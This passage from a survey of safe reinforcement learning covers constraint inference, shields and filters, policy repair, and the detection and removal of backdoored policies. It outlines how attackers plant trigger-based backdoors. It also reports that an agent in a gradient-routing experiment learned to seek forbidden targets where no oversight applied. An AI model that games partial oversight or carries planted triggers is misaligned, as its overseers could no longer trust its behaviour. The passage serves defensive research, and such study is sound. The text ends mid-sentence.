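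When nobody can write the cost function, an algorithm can infer the constraint from people's comparisons of behaviours. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost function and sets the threshold to zero. A zero threshold can still allow accidents if costs can be negative, because subtracting (1 − γ)κ from the cost at every step turns any limit κ into a limit of zero. In the bridge example, this subtraction makes an ordinary step cost −0.018 and the crossing 0.982, and the robot may still cross 20 per cent of the time.

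*OSIL* (2026) works offline from a larger dataset and a set of trajectories that people have marked as undesirable. It has no reward data, so it trains the actor to imitate the dataset while a learned cost critic penalises risky actions. A single number sets the balance between imitation and avoiding risk. The method suits developers who can recognise a bad run but can't say which step made it bad. The cost critic has to infer the step, so it may assign a high cost to a harmless action that often appears in bad runs.

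Demonstrations are another source of information about safety constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded 40 safe runs for each of four tasks by steering the robots with a keyboard. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations, penalises unfamiliar states, and caps the value of actions taken in them.

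On a navigation task, SafeQIL had an average cost of 34.2, compared with 49.2 for an unconstrained agent and zero for the human. Two earlier methods that infer constraints from demonstrations did worse than the unconstrained agent, with costs of 62.6 and 63.0. The difference may come from the underlying learning algorithm, because unconstrained agents trained with PPO at the matching settings had costs of 61.0 and 57.2. The inferred constraints apparently had almost no effect on this task. On a second task, which had boundaries to respect, one of these two methods reduced the cost from about 400 to 5.5.

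Demonstrations can also mislead because unfamiliar states are not necessarily dangerous. Suppose the human drivers always took the long road. The bridge and the two stops along the detour are then unfamiliar, but the goal is familiar. A robot that starts at the bridge reaches a familiar state in one move if it crosses and in three if it detours, so a penalty on unfamiliar states favors crossing.

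Safe-RULE depends on a different label, which separates poisoned data from clean data. If 15 per cent of a dataset is poisoned and the detector misses a third of the poison, about 5.6 per cent of the data labelled clean is still poisoned and carries false costs of zero. In Jiang and colleagues' own attacks, 5 per cent could be enough to make a policy unsafe. They acknowledge that the method cannot remove the influence of poison that nobody has identified.

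## Can unsafe actions be blocked, and the blocks used to repair the policy?

A developer can block unsafe actions without changing the policy by adding a separate component that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones before the agent carries them out. Some methods then train the policy on the replacements so that fewer of its actions need replacing.

### Masks, shields and filters

An *action mask* removes forbidden actions from the agent's options in each state. For example, it can remove crossing from the bridge robot's options. The developer has to list the unsafe actions in every state, which is easy for a weak bridge but harder when the danger lies several moves ahead. If the bridge had no detour, the mask would have to apply at the depot instead, as the second section explained.

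A *shield* replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one. The standard reference is *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), Zhou, Gao and colleagues describe shielding as screening out unsafe actions and changing the reward to encourage safe ones. To build a shield, the developer needs a formal safety rule and a simplified finite-state model of the environment.

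*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a *safety filter* that does the same job directly in continuous environments, where states include quantities such as a car's position and speed. The filter relies on a *safe set*, the states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A car heading for a wall leaves this set when it is too close to brake in time, before it crashes.

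Some filters check an action by simulating the next few seconds with a model of the environment. Others start from a known safe set and slow the agent down as it nears the boundary. Researchers can also compute the largest safe set in advance, but exact computation becomes impractical with more than six continuous state variables, so they approximate the set with neural networks.

A developer without a model of the environment can train a filter by trial and error. In Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani's *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an adversarial agent first learns to violate the safety rules as often as possible. Its critic then estimates how much harm could follow from any action. When the estimate for the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy takes over, but the task policy itself does not change.

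In the bridge example, if a crossing has a cost of 1, the adversary's critic assigns a value of 1 to crossing and 0.9 to the short road, because the adversary would cross next. A threshold of 0.95 blocks only the crossing, so the robot takes the detour and earns 7.29. A threshold of 0.5 also blocks the short road, so the robot takes the long road and earns 8.1. The lower threshold raises the return here, but it would reduce the return in a layout where the detour was the fastest safe route.

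Rahman and colleagues report an average safety score of over 75 per cent in environments that differed from the training environment. The score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, so a robot that crashes three-quarters of the way through every episode would score 75 per cent.

They also describe a deadlock that can affect any agent with two policies, in which the task policy repeatedly moves the agent towards danger and the safety policy moves it away. If the bridge robot's filter sent it back to the depot after every attempted crossing, the robot would go back and forth forever unless it learned from the interventions.

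### What an agent loses by training under a filter

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained under an ideal filter can do as well as the best policy that never fails. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent proposes an action, the filter may replace it, and the agent learns from what happens next. Their theorem has three parts:

- The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever policy it is following.
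- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one.
- If a policy comes within ε (epsilon) of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

The third part holds because, with the filter in place, every policy takes only safe actions, so none can earn a higher return than the best safe policy. The best safe policy never triggers the filter, so it can still earn its full return.

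This argument requires a perfect filter, which replaces every action that could take the agent out of the safe set and leaves every other action unchanged. It also holds only if episodes start inside the safe set, the environment and rewards don't change over time, and the developer keeps the same filter on after training. The argument fails if the filter is overcautious. For example, if the filter also blocked the long road, the bridge robot could earn no more than 7.29.

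The theorem is consistent with the second section, where Q-learning under a filter earned 7.29 however long it trained, because the robot credits a different action in each case. In the second section, it credited the outcome to the detour it actually took, so the value of crossing stayed at 10. In the filtered environment, it credits the outcome to the crossing it proposed. If each update moves a value a tenth of the way to its target, the value of crossing falls towards 8.1, which also lowers the value of the short road. After 18 deliveries, the short road has a lower value than the long road, and from then on the robot earns 8.1.

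Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles inside a walled area. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by the filter's fallback actions, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a state known to be safe. With this filter, the car committed no violations in five training runs per task. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered methods. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

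The first filter could be strict because a stopped car is always safe in these tasks. A drone or a car on a motorway has no such simple fallback, so the result may not carry over to them. The agents also learned from scratch, whereas a developer with an unsafe policy would add the filter after training. In Wu and colleagues' narrow-passage test, described in the first section, adding a filter lowered the return.

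### Does the policy learn the rule?

After those 18 deliveries, the bridge robot still values crossing at 8.39 and the detour at 8.1. It takes the long road from the depot, but if it started at the bridge, it would try to cross and only the filter would stop it. More practice at the bridge lowers the value of crossing only to 8.1, the same as the detour, because the filter replaces each attempted crossing with the detour. The robot therefore does not learn to prefer the detour, and a policy that is optimal with the filter can be unsafe without it.

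*RECREG* (2026), which trains a task policy alongside a backup policy, describes a related problem. If the shield mistakenly allows unsafe actions early in training and they earn a high reward, the task policy can get stuck proposing them. The designer has to add a mechanism to correct this.

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents retain when blocking stops. A simulated point had to move between random positions on a plane with a circular danger zone in the middle. During training, the researchers blocked unsafe moves either by replacing them with the best safe move or by leaving the agent where it was. They then switched off the blocking and recorded 5,000 test runs for each combination of method and setting.

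The researchers' own method, GCSL-NF, treats each of an agent's past runs as a successful route to wherever it ended and trains the agent to imitate it. If a run missed its original goal, the method also counts that against the actions the agent took. In some settings, they also labelled every unsafe action as a failure. With blocking turned off, almost all versions of GCSL-NF reached the goal accurately and stayed out of the core of the danger zone.

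Other methods learned less from the same blocking. Two methods that only imitate past runs avoided the core better when the blocker substituted a safe move, but they reached the goal less accurately than GCSL-NF and got worse when the blocker left the agent in place. This may be because an agent stuck at the edge of the zone ends its run far from the goal. GCSL-NF counts that run as a failure, whereas pure imitation treats it as a successful route to the edge.

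The agents in the test learned under the rule from the beginning, so the test doesn't show that blocking can remove an established habit. Zhang and colleagues measure safety by entries into the inner core, which has half the radius of the full zone. They do not claim a formal guarantee.

### Training the policy on its corrections

Zhou and colleagues use the replacements to repair an already trained policy. At every step, their safety controller checks whether, after the policy's proposed action, some sequence of actions would keep the system safe for a fixed number of steps. If none exists, it substitutes a different action. They repair the policy by changing the network's parameters so that the controller intervenes as rarely as possible. The developer needs access to the network but not to its original training data.

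One reason to repair the policy is computing time. In the driving simulation, the policy took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, while the controller took 0.39 seconds to check and replace one. The car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds, so the controller would be too slow for a real road.

The basic method, which they call *naive* repair, has four steps:

1. Run the policy and the safety controller together and record what the system does in each state.
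2. Train the policy to imitate all the records collected so far.
3. Run the pair again.
4. Stop when the controller no longer intervenes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

This method's weakness is that the controller picks any safe action, even a poor one. In the bridge example, the policy learns to detour at the bridge, but it also imitates its own choice of the short road, because the controller never blocked it. The repaired robot earns 7.29, the same as the robot with the crossing masked. If the controller had picked standing still as the safe action, the robot would have learned to stand still.

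Zhou and colleagues bound the extra cost of the interventions over an episode of H steps, where the policy starts out optimal and each step costs between 0 and 1:

extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions. The last term grows with the square of the episode length. For 100 steps, it is 4,950 × ε₃, but the total cost of an episode can't exceed 101, so the bound is informative only if fewer than about 2 per cent of episodes have three or more interventions. Repeated interventions could add a large cost, but the bound doesn't show that they do.

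The improved method looks for the safe policy that deviates least from the original one. It starts with the naively repaired policy and records its safe trajectories. An optimiser then shifts each trajectory towards what the original policy would have done, while keeping every state safe. The policy trains on the shifted trajectories, naive repair removes any new interventions, and the process repeats until the deviation stops shrinking.

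The first test was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The trained policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but exceeded a newly imposed speed limit on arrival. The policy from naive repair took 89.3 steps, and the one from the improved method took 84.9 without any interventions.

In the second test, a simulated car trained to drive at 8 metres per second hit a patch of ice on a roundabout and slid out of its lane. The safety rule required it to return to the lane within five seconds.

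| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original, with ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Improved repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The researchers then removed the ice. The naively repaired car still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, while the other repaired car stayed in its lane. The naive repair had trained the policy to make a correction that was wrong under normal conditions.

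The safe policy that deviates least from the original is not always the best one, because the method compares actions, not returns. The bridge robot could take the long road, which changes one of its three moves and earns 8.1, or the short road and the detour, which changes one of four. The second route changes a smaller share of moves but earns less, 7.29.

The evidence for safety is also limited. The driving test used ten trajectories per round, and a policy that still needed help in one run out of ten would complete all ten without help about a third of the time.

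### Searching for failures

Interventions reveal only the failures that occur while the controller is running. Counterexample-guided repair searches for failures by looking for *counterexamples*, which are starting states from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes an algorithm with two nested loops.

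The outer loop searches for counterexamples, passes them to the inner loop for removal, and searches again. The search tool can be a *falsifier*, which finds real failures but may miss some, or a *verifier*, which always finds a failure if there is one. If the outer loop ends because a verifier finds no failures, the policy is safe from every starting state the developer specified.

The inner loop removes the known counterexamples by repeating two updates:

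1. Train a safety critic until it gives every current counterexample a negative value.
2. Train the policy to earn as much return as possible while the critic gives all the known counterexamples a value of at least zero.

The critic estimates the lowest safety score along the path ahead, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. Unsafe states have negative scores. The critic replaces simulation because running the environment after every small change to the policy would be slow. The cost critics in Safe-RULE instead predict the total cost of a run.

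The critic needs repair too, because its mistakes can hide a failure. If the robot starts at the bridge and crosses, but the critic rates this as safe, the constraint appears to hold and the second update does not correct the policy. The first update corrects the critic's rating.

The inner loop can still run forever. Suppose the robot could also drive through a deep river. The critic learns that crossing the bridge is unsafe, and the policy switches to the river. The next update teaches the critic that the river is unsafe, but the policy no longer crosses the bridge, so the critic may forget that crossing is dangerous. The policy can then return to the bridge. Boetius and Leue suggest preventing this by keeping earlier unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data.

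The outer loop may not end either, because each repair can create new failures. The paper contains no experiments, and Boetius and Leue list an evaluation as future work, so it does not show how often either problem arises or how much the repairs reduce return.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also aims to produce a repaired controller that passes verification. It distinguishes methods that correct one step at a time from those that change whole trajectories. Correcting single steps is simpler but requires a *losing set*, the states from which failure is eventually unavoidable. Trajectory-level repair can instead go back and change an earlier decision.

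### Limiting a repair to the states that need it

The driving test showed that a repair can spread to states where the original behaviour was right. One way to prevent this is to keep the original policy and add a correction that switches on only when needed. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) estimates how safe and how recoverable each state is and uses those estimates to decide when to intervene.

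The researchers tested the edited policy on 1,708 driving scenarios. The original policy had collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The edited policy avoided failure in 117 of those (48 per cent) but failed in 13 of the 1,464 scenarios where the original had been safe, so total failures fell from 244 to 140. Further reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios severely damaged the policy's existing skills.

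Another option is to mix the repairs with examples of behaviour that should stay the same. *AeroRSI* (2026), a study of drone navigation that was not about safety, found that training a policy only on repairs also changes its behaviour in other situations. If many repairs involve turning, the drone starts to turn too often during the rest of the flight. The method therefore also trains the policy on its own current choices in states from successful flights, and replays repairs from the previous round.

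It also avoids penalising the original action directly, because that action may be correct in other states. A developer repairing the bridge robot could similarly raise the probability of the detour without separately penalising crossing. The probability of crossing would fall anyway, since the probabilities must sum to one.

People can choose where a repair applies. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's *Interactive Explanations* (2021) let players correct an agent in a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* by choosing the relevant features of a situation, a better action and a goal. The system practised in a small test level for 5 to 30 seconds, then replaced the policy in every state with those features. The choice of features therefore determines how far the change spreads. If a robot must be kept off one unsafe bridge, "at a bridge" would also keep it off sound bridges, while "at this bridge in daylight"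 would let it cross the unsafe one at night.

### Correcting actions without access to the network

Repair needs access to the network's parameters, which a company that buys a finished controller may not have. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) corrects the policy's output instead. The method runs the policy with random noise added to its actions to collect enough failures. It then scores each trajectory by how well it meets the safety specification and trains a small network to predict that score from a state and an action.

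During operation, the system checks every action against this prediction. If the predicted score is too low, it adjusts the action in up to three small steps, each in the direction that raises the score. This suits actions that can change gradually, such as the force of a motor, but not a choice between crossing and detouring.

Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR on five simulated robot-arm tasks, with two trained policies for each. The prediction network classified between 83 and 94 per cent of cases correctly, and the corrections added an average of 1.3 milliseconds per step. On a peg-insertion task, the success rate rose from 82 to 86 per cent for one policy and from 92 to 98 per cent for the other. On a ball-balancing task with a strict tolerance, the success rate rose from 21 to 29 per cent for one policy.

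These figures measure whether the robot completed its task, which is how Wang and colleagues define safety in their experiments, so they don't show whether the method would prevent a collision. The adjustment procedure comes from research on adversarial examples, which uses it to find small changes that fool a network. A corrected action may therefore get a better score without being safer.

The training labels add to this risk because they give every action in a trajectory the same score. Harmless moves in a failed run are therefore scored as badly as the one that caused the failure.

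### Whether to keep the filter on

The bridge example separates the effects of blocking, training and imitation. The robot in the table is greedy, and the last column shows which action it chooses if the developer removes the filter or the filter fails.

| What the developer does | Return from the depot | Choice at the bridge without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a filter | 7.29 | Crosses |
| Continues training under the filter | 8.1 | Crosses |
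| Also subtracts 0.5 for every blocked action | 8.1 | Detours |
| Trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrections | 7.29 | Detours |

The third row combines the benefits of the others. Under the filter, a blocked crossing leads to the same outcome as a detour but earns 0.5 less, so any penalty above zero makes the detour better. Without the filter, the penalty must exceed 1.9. After 15 deliveries, the robot prefers the detour at the bridge and the long road at the depot.

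However, the crossing is then worth 8.094, just below the detour's 8.1, so a single exploratory crossing without the filter would bring the habit back. A filter works immediately and can stay in place as long as the danger lasts, but when it fails, nothing stops the policy from acting on the habit.

A repair changes the policy itself, but without a verifier the developer can't be sure that it covers every state. *SafeAdapt* aims for updates that the developer can certify as safe in advance from the network's parameters, with no filter at run time. If a repair has no such certificate, the developer can leave the filter on and log each override to find the states that the repair missed.

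## Can the behaviour be found and disabled inside the network?

Developers who can access a policy's network can try to disable an unsafe behaviour inside it, without changing the reward or blocking any actions. Each unit in the network, called a *neuron*, turns the signals it receives into a number, its *activation*. The *weights*, learned in training, determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. Some methods reset the neurons behind a behaviour or change activations while the agent runs. Others clean up the observation before it reaches the network. The best results so far are for behaviour that someone planted on purpose.

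### Planted behaviour

A *backdoor* is a harmful behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a particular pattern (the *trigger*). An attacker trains the agent with a very high reward for a harmful action whenever the trigger is present, then passes the policy on to others. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the agent behaves normally without the trigger. Safe-RULE instead deals with poisoned datasets that make a policy unsafe in everyday use.

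Suppose a bridge robot takes the safe route unless there is a white sticker in the corner of its camera image, in which case it crosses the bridge. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the trigger from the observation and leaves the network unchanged. The developer first runs the agent in a trusted environment to estimate a *safe subspace*, which captures how normal observations vary. The method then projects every observation onto this subspace and discards whatever lies outside it. If the corner of the image is always black in the trusted environment, the projection removes the sticker by turning the corner black again before the image reaches the policy.

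They prove that the policy then comes within ε of the best possible return, even with the trigger present, if the number of clean interactions is on the order of

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where D is the number of dimensions of the state. Halving ε takes four times as many interactions, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 10,000 times as many.

The proof assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. If the trigger were the robot's "late" flag, which is sometimes on in normal operation, the projection would not remove it. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for agents that control radio networks, relies on the same assumption and suits buyers who can neither retrain nor inspect the policy. It reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states, so some applications may need far fewer than the theoretical number.

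### Resetting the neurons that respond to the trigger

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, change the network itself. The developer needs the policy, its value network and a clean environment, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The method has three steps:

1. Search for a small, compact change to the observation that raises the agent's own value estimates as much as possible. The attacker's reward taught the agent to expect a high return when the trigger appears, so this search tends to find something like the trigger.
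2. Add the pattern to every observation and run the agent. If the true return falls by at least 90 per cent of the largest possible difference, treat the policy as backdoored.
3. Find the 10 to 30 neurons with the highest activations when the pattern is present and reset them to zero. Then retrain the whole network on the true rewards with the pattern present, while limiting how far the policy's action probabilities move in clean states.

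The table gives average scores in four Atari games for five backdoored policies per game. In the rows marked "yes", the researchers added the real trigger to every observation.

| Game | Trigger present | Backdoored policy | More training in the clean environment | Projection (Bharti and colleagues) | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | No | 298 | 317 | 142 | 320 |
| Breakout | Yes | 8 | 11 | 140 | 269 |
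| Space Invaders | No | 610 | 614 | 238 | 529 |
| Space Invaders | Yes | 19 | 21 | 325 | 543 |
| Qbert | No | 13,488 | 13,151 | 4,941 | 13,389 |
| Qbert | Yes | 150 | 173 | 6,180 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | No | 1,719 | 1,785 | 932 | 1,741 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 146 | 159 | 853 | 1,686 |

More training in the clean environment had almost no effect on the backdoor, because the agent never encountered the trigger there. Projection made the trigger much less harmful, but the agent lost 46 to 63 per cent of its original score even when the trigger was absent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the projection distorts some normal observations. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, whereas Bharti and colleagues report that projection performed well on two Atari games.

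Resetting the neurons was essential. When Chen and colleagues retrained the policy with the reconstructed pattern but did not reset the neurons, the real trigger still reduced the Qbert score to zero. In a combat game played by a team of agents, the win rate when the trigger appeared was 6.7 per cent without the reset and 90.7 per cent with it. The reconstructed pattern is seldom identical to the real trigger, so a policy can learn to ignore the pattern and still respond to the trigger. But the two strongly activate many of the same neurons, so resetting those neurons weakens the response to both.

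Detection was less reliable in a contest between two simulated humanoids. The researchers tested ten policies, five of them backdoored, and the reported F1 score of 0.667 means that the method misjudged at least three.

### Working from recorded failures

When a developer has no environment that is certain to be free of the attacker's trigger, *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) can be used in the environment where the agent already operates. It collects runs in which the agent failed and fits a model to identify the steps that mattered most to the outcome. A second model finds the smallest part of the observation that still leads the policy to the same action at those steps, and the method treats this part as the trigger. It then retrains the policy to earn more reward in the operating environment while staying close to its old behaviour in states without the trigger.

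In Space Invaders, the average score rose from 108 to 833 in the operating environment and from 685 to 835 in the clean one. In the humanoid contest, the win rate rose from 17.9 to 48.2 per cent in the operating environment and stayed at about 50 per cent in the clean one. Retraining without identifying the trigger recovered much of the Space Invaders score (639), but the humanoid's win rate was only 27.8 per cent, and in the clean environment it fell to 38.4 per cent.

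The method assumes that there is only one trigger and, if the trigger is a pattern in the observation, that its shape and position are fixed. It works only after the backdoor has caused failures, although 20 failed runs were enough in the experiments. This makes it unsuitable when a single failure, such as one crossing of the weak bridge, could kill someone.

Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the return in the clean environment can change. The limit depends on the largest *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ, at any clean state. Their algorithm controls the average over clean states, so it could miss a large change in a rarely visited state.

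A trigger can also be an action, such as an opponent in a competitive game standing still for a few steps to make the agent fail. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo et al., 2023) detects such backdoors from the drop in the agent's accumulated reward several steps after activation, then unlearns the behaviour. The repaired agents' win rates are at least 3 per cent higher than those achieved with earlier repair methods.

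Newer defences such as *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) act while the agent is running, which makes them more like the safety filters in the previous section. *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte-Carlo planning, which simulates possible futures before choosing an action, and *PolicyGuard* works step by step.

### Why a trigger makes a behaviour easier to find

A developer who has a backdoor's trigger can compare the same state with and without it, and any difference inside the network is due to the backdoor. Chen and colleagues describe the backdoor as a shortcut, a small set of neurons that connects the trigger directly to the harmful action. The developer also knows to change the policy only in states that contain the trigger.

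An ordinary unsafe habit has none of these advantages. The bridge robot from the earlier sections learned to cross the bridge along with everything else it learned about roads and bridges. The neurons that detect the bridge are probably also the ones it needs to choose the detour. Its choice of the short road at the depot is also part of the habit.

BIRD and SHINE would both miss this habit, because they look for behaviour that lowers the return. A delivery over the bridge earns 9.0, more than any other route, so BIRD would detect no fall in return and SHINE would not count the delivery as a failure. Replacing the return with a safety cost might fix this, but if the bridge counted as a clean state, the limit on changes in clean states would preserve most of the habit. The softmax robot crosses on 87 per cent of its visits to the bridge, and with a KL divergence limit of 0.01 there, retraining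 could reduce this only to about 82 per cent. The developer would have to exempt the bridge from the limit by hand.

### Steering a trained policy

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for an ordinary learned behaviour inside a fairly large policy that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it could be anywhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time.

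The researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 32,768 activations arranged in 128 grids, or *channels*. In 11 of the channels, the high activations were at the position matching the cheese's location in the maze. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere.

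The researchers had only partial control over the agent. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations of all 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was in a different place. This changed the agent's most likely action at the point of choice in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Some of the remaining 60 per cent may not be failures, since the same first move can lead to either place.

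The researchers measured how well they could steer the agent to a chosen square by averaging its probability of taking the right step along the direct path. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step direct path less than 3 per cent of the time, though it could still arrive after a few wrong turns. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

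A second technique subtracts a *steering vector*. The researchers recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent ran. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent there more strongly, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. Going to the corner was the unwanted habit, so subtracting vectors suppressed only the behaviour the designers wanted.

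Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The same method would be a poor way to correct the bridge robot. If a developer subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without a weak bridge in view, the robot might act as if the bridge weren't there and so have no reason to take the detour. A bridge vector may also work only in a narrow range of states, since the cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

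Steering leaves the weights as they were, so the original behaviour returns as soon as the developer stops applying the edit.

### Deciding in advance where a behaviour will be

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, avoid the search by choosing during training which part of the network will learn a behaviour. A network learns from *gradients*, signals that pass backwards through it and show how each weight should change. The researchers block these signals in some parts of the network, depending on the training example. If h is the activation of a layer and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer outputs

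m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the gradient. The output is therefore always h, but only the neurons with m = 1 learn from that example. After training, the developer can *ablate* the part that learned the unwanted behaviour, which means deleting it or switching it off.

In their reinforcement-learning experiment, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The supervisor could tell which one the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were. The policy network had two parts, called *experts*, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached a diamond or ghost under oversight, only the expert for that object learned from the episode, and the gate learned to select it. All other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used the diamond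 expert alone.

They compared this with an agent that received a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other diamond or ghost. That agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts that were not under oversight. Another agent trained only on episodes with oversight and failed to learn the task. The diamond expert performed reasonably well with oversight of only 1 per cent of the squares. At 5 per cent, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. The researchers measured average return, which does not show how often the agent still reached a ghost.

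Cloud and colleagues explain the result by *absorption*. The ghost expert learns features from the few labelled examples, and these features are also useful in unlabelled cases. Because the ghost expert already handles those cases, training does less to build the same behaviour into the rest of the network. Absorption could help with the warehouse robot whose cameras record only some of its walkway crossings.

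The developer has to know which behaviour to isolate and plan for it before training, so the method can't repair a robot that already crosses the bridge. Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that language models pruned to remove a concept after training can relearn it very quickly, perhaps because it is hard to identify which part of a network is responsible. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the 2026 study discussed earlier, applies routing to language models, again during training.

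The agent must also behave sensibly after the ablation. The diamond expert could do this because it had learned a complete task of its own. If a bridge robot learned to cross in one part of its network and had rarely practised the detour, deleting that part would stop it from crossing but leave it with no good alternative.

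## How much performance is lost elsewhere?

Removing an unsafe action usually lowers an agent's return. Part of the loss is return that even the best safe policy gives up. A better method would avoid the rest, which Ye and colleagues call over-unlearning.

original − edited = (original − best safe) + (best safe − edited)

In the bridge example, masking the crossing cost the robot 1.71, of which 0.9 was the price of safety and 0.81 was collateral damage.

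Suppose the robot also works at a second site with the same layout but a safe bridge. If it stops crossing there and takes the long road, it again loses 0.9. The whole loss is collateral damage, because crossing was safe.

Making a policy safe can also improve its performance. A policy trained on poisoned data may be both unsafe and bad at its task, so the best safe policy has a higher return than the original. In that case, a repair can raise the overall return and still reduce performance in situations where the original policy acted safely.

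### How an edit spreads to other states

A linear model is the simplest illustration of how an edit in one state affects another through a network's shared weights. It describes each bridge by a vector of features, such as width and surface, and computes the value of crossing by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. To lower the value at the weak bridge, training subtracts a multiple of that bridge's features from the weights. If the two bridges' feature vectors have the same magnitude, the value at the sound bridge falls by the same amount times the *cosine* of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if the bridges share no features.

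Suppose the cosine is 0.8. At both bridges, crossing is worth 10 and the detour 8.1.

| Cut at the weak bridge | Crossing the weak bridge | Crossing the sound bridge | Greedy robot at the weak bridge | Greedy robot at the sound bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 8.1 | 8.48 | Tied | Crosses |
| 2.1 | 7.9 | 8.32 | Detours | Crosses |
| 2.375 | 7.625 | 8.1 | Detours | Tied |
| 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | Detours | Detours |

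Only a cut between 1.9 and 2.375 corrects the robot at the weak bridge without changing what it does at the sound one. The upper limit is 1.9 / 0.8, so it falls towards 1.9 as the bridges become harder to tell apart.

A cut in this range offers little protection if the robot keeps learning from the true reward. The robot prefers the weak bridge again after three exploratory crossings, compared with twelve after a cut of 6.5. A longer-lasting correction therefore needs a larger cut, which harms performance more at the sound bridge.

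The softmax robot has no good setting. At a temperature of 1, a cut of 6.5 reduces crossing at the weak bridge to 1 per cent, but it also reduces crossing at the sound bridge from 87 to 3.6 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1, a cut of about 2.36 is enough for the weak bridge, but the robot then crosses the sound bridge only 53 per cent of the time.

The lowest feature correlation that Zabounidis and colleagues measured was 0.4. Even at that level, a cut of 6.5 lowers the value of crossing the sound bridge by 2.6, which is enough to stop the robot from using it.

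The developer can train on the sound bridge at the same time to hold its value at 10. This works exactly in the linear model, but it also raises the weak bridge's value, so training has to push about 2.8 times as hard against the weak bridge's features to lower that value by the same amount.

It also only partly protects other sound bridges. Suppose there are several sound bridges, and every pair of bridges has a cosine of 0.8. With one sound bridge in the retain set, the value of crossing a sound bridge outside it falls by 2.9 instead of 5.2, and the robot still stops using that bridge. With three in the retain set, the value falls by about 1.5 and the robot keeps using the bridge.

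Ye and colleagues also attribute over-unlearning in their decremental method to the retention term acting late. Before the first update, the edited values equal the old ones, so the retention term is zero and only the forgetting term moves the weights. The retention term starts to counteract the forgetting term only after some damage has occurred.

They argue that environment poisoning avoids this because the agent learns something new instead of erasing what it knows. They also expect it not to overwrite old skills, since the states, actions and rewards stay the same. But learning from false transitions changes which states the agent visits, and its old skills can get worse in states it stops visiting.

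### Which states matter most

The *performance difference lemma* converts damage in single states into lost return. For an old policy π and an edited policy π′,

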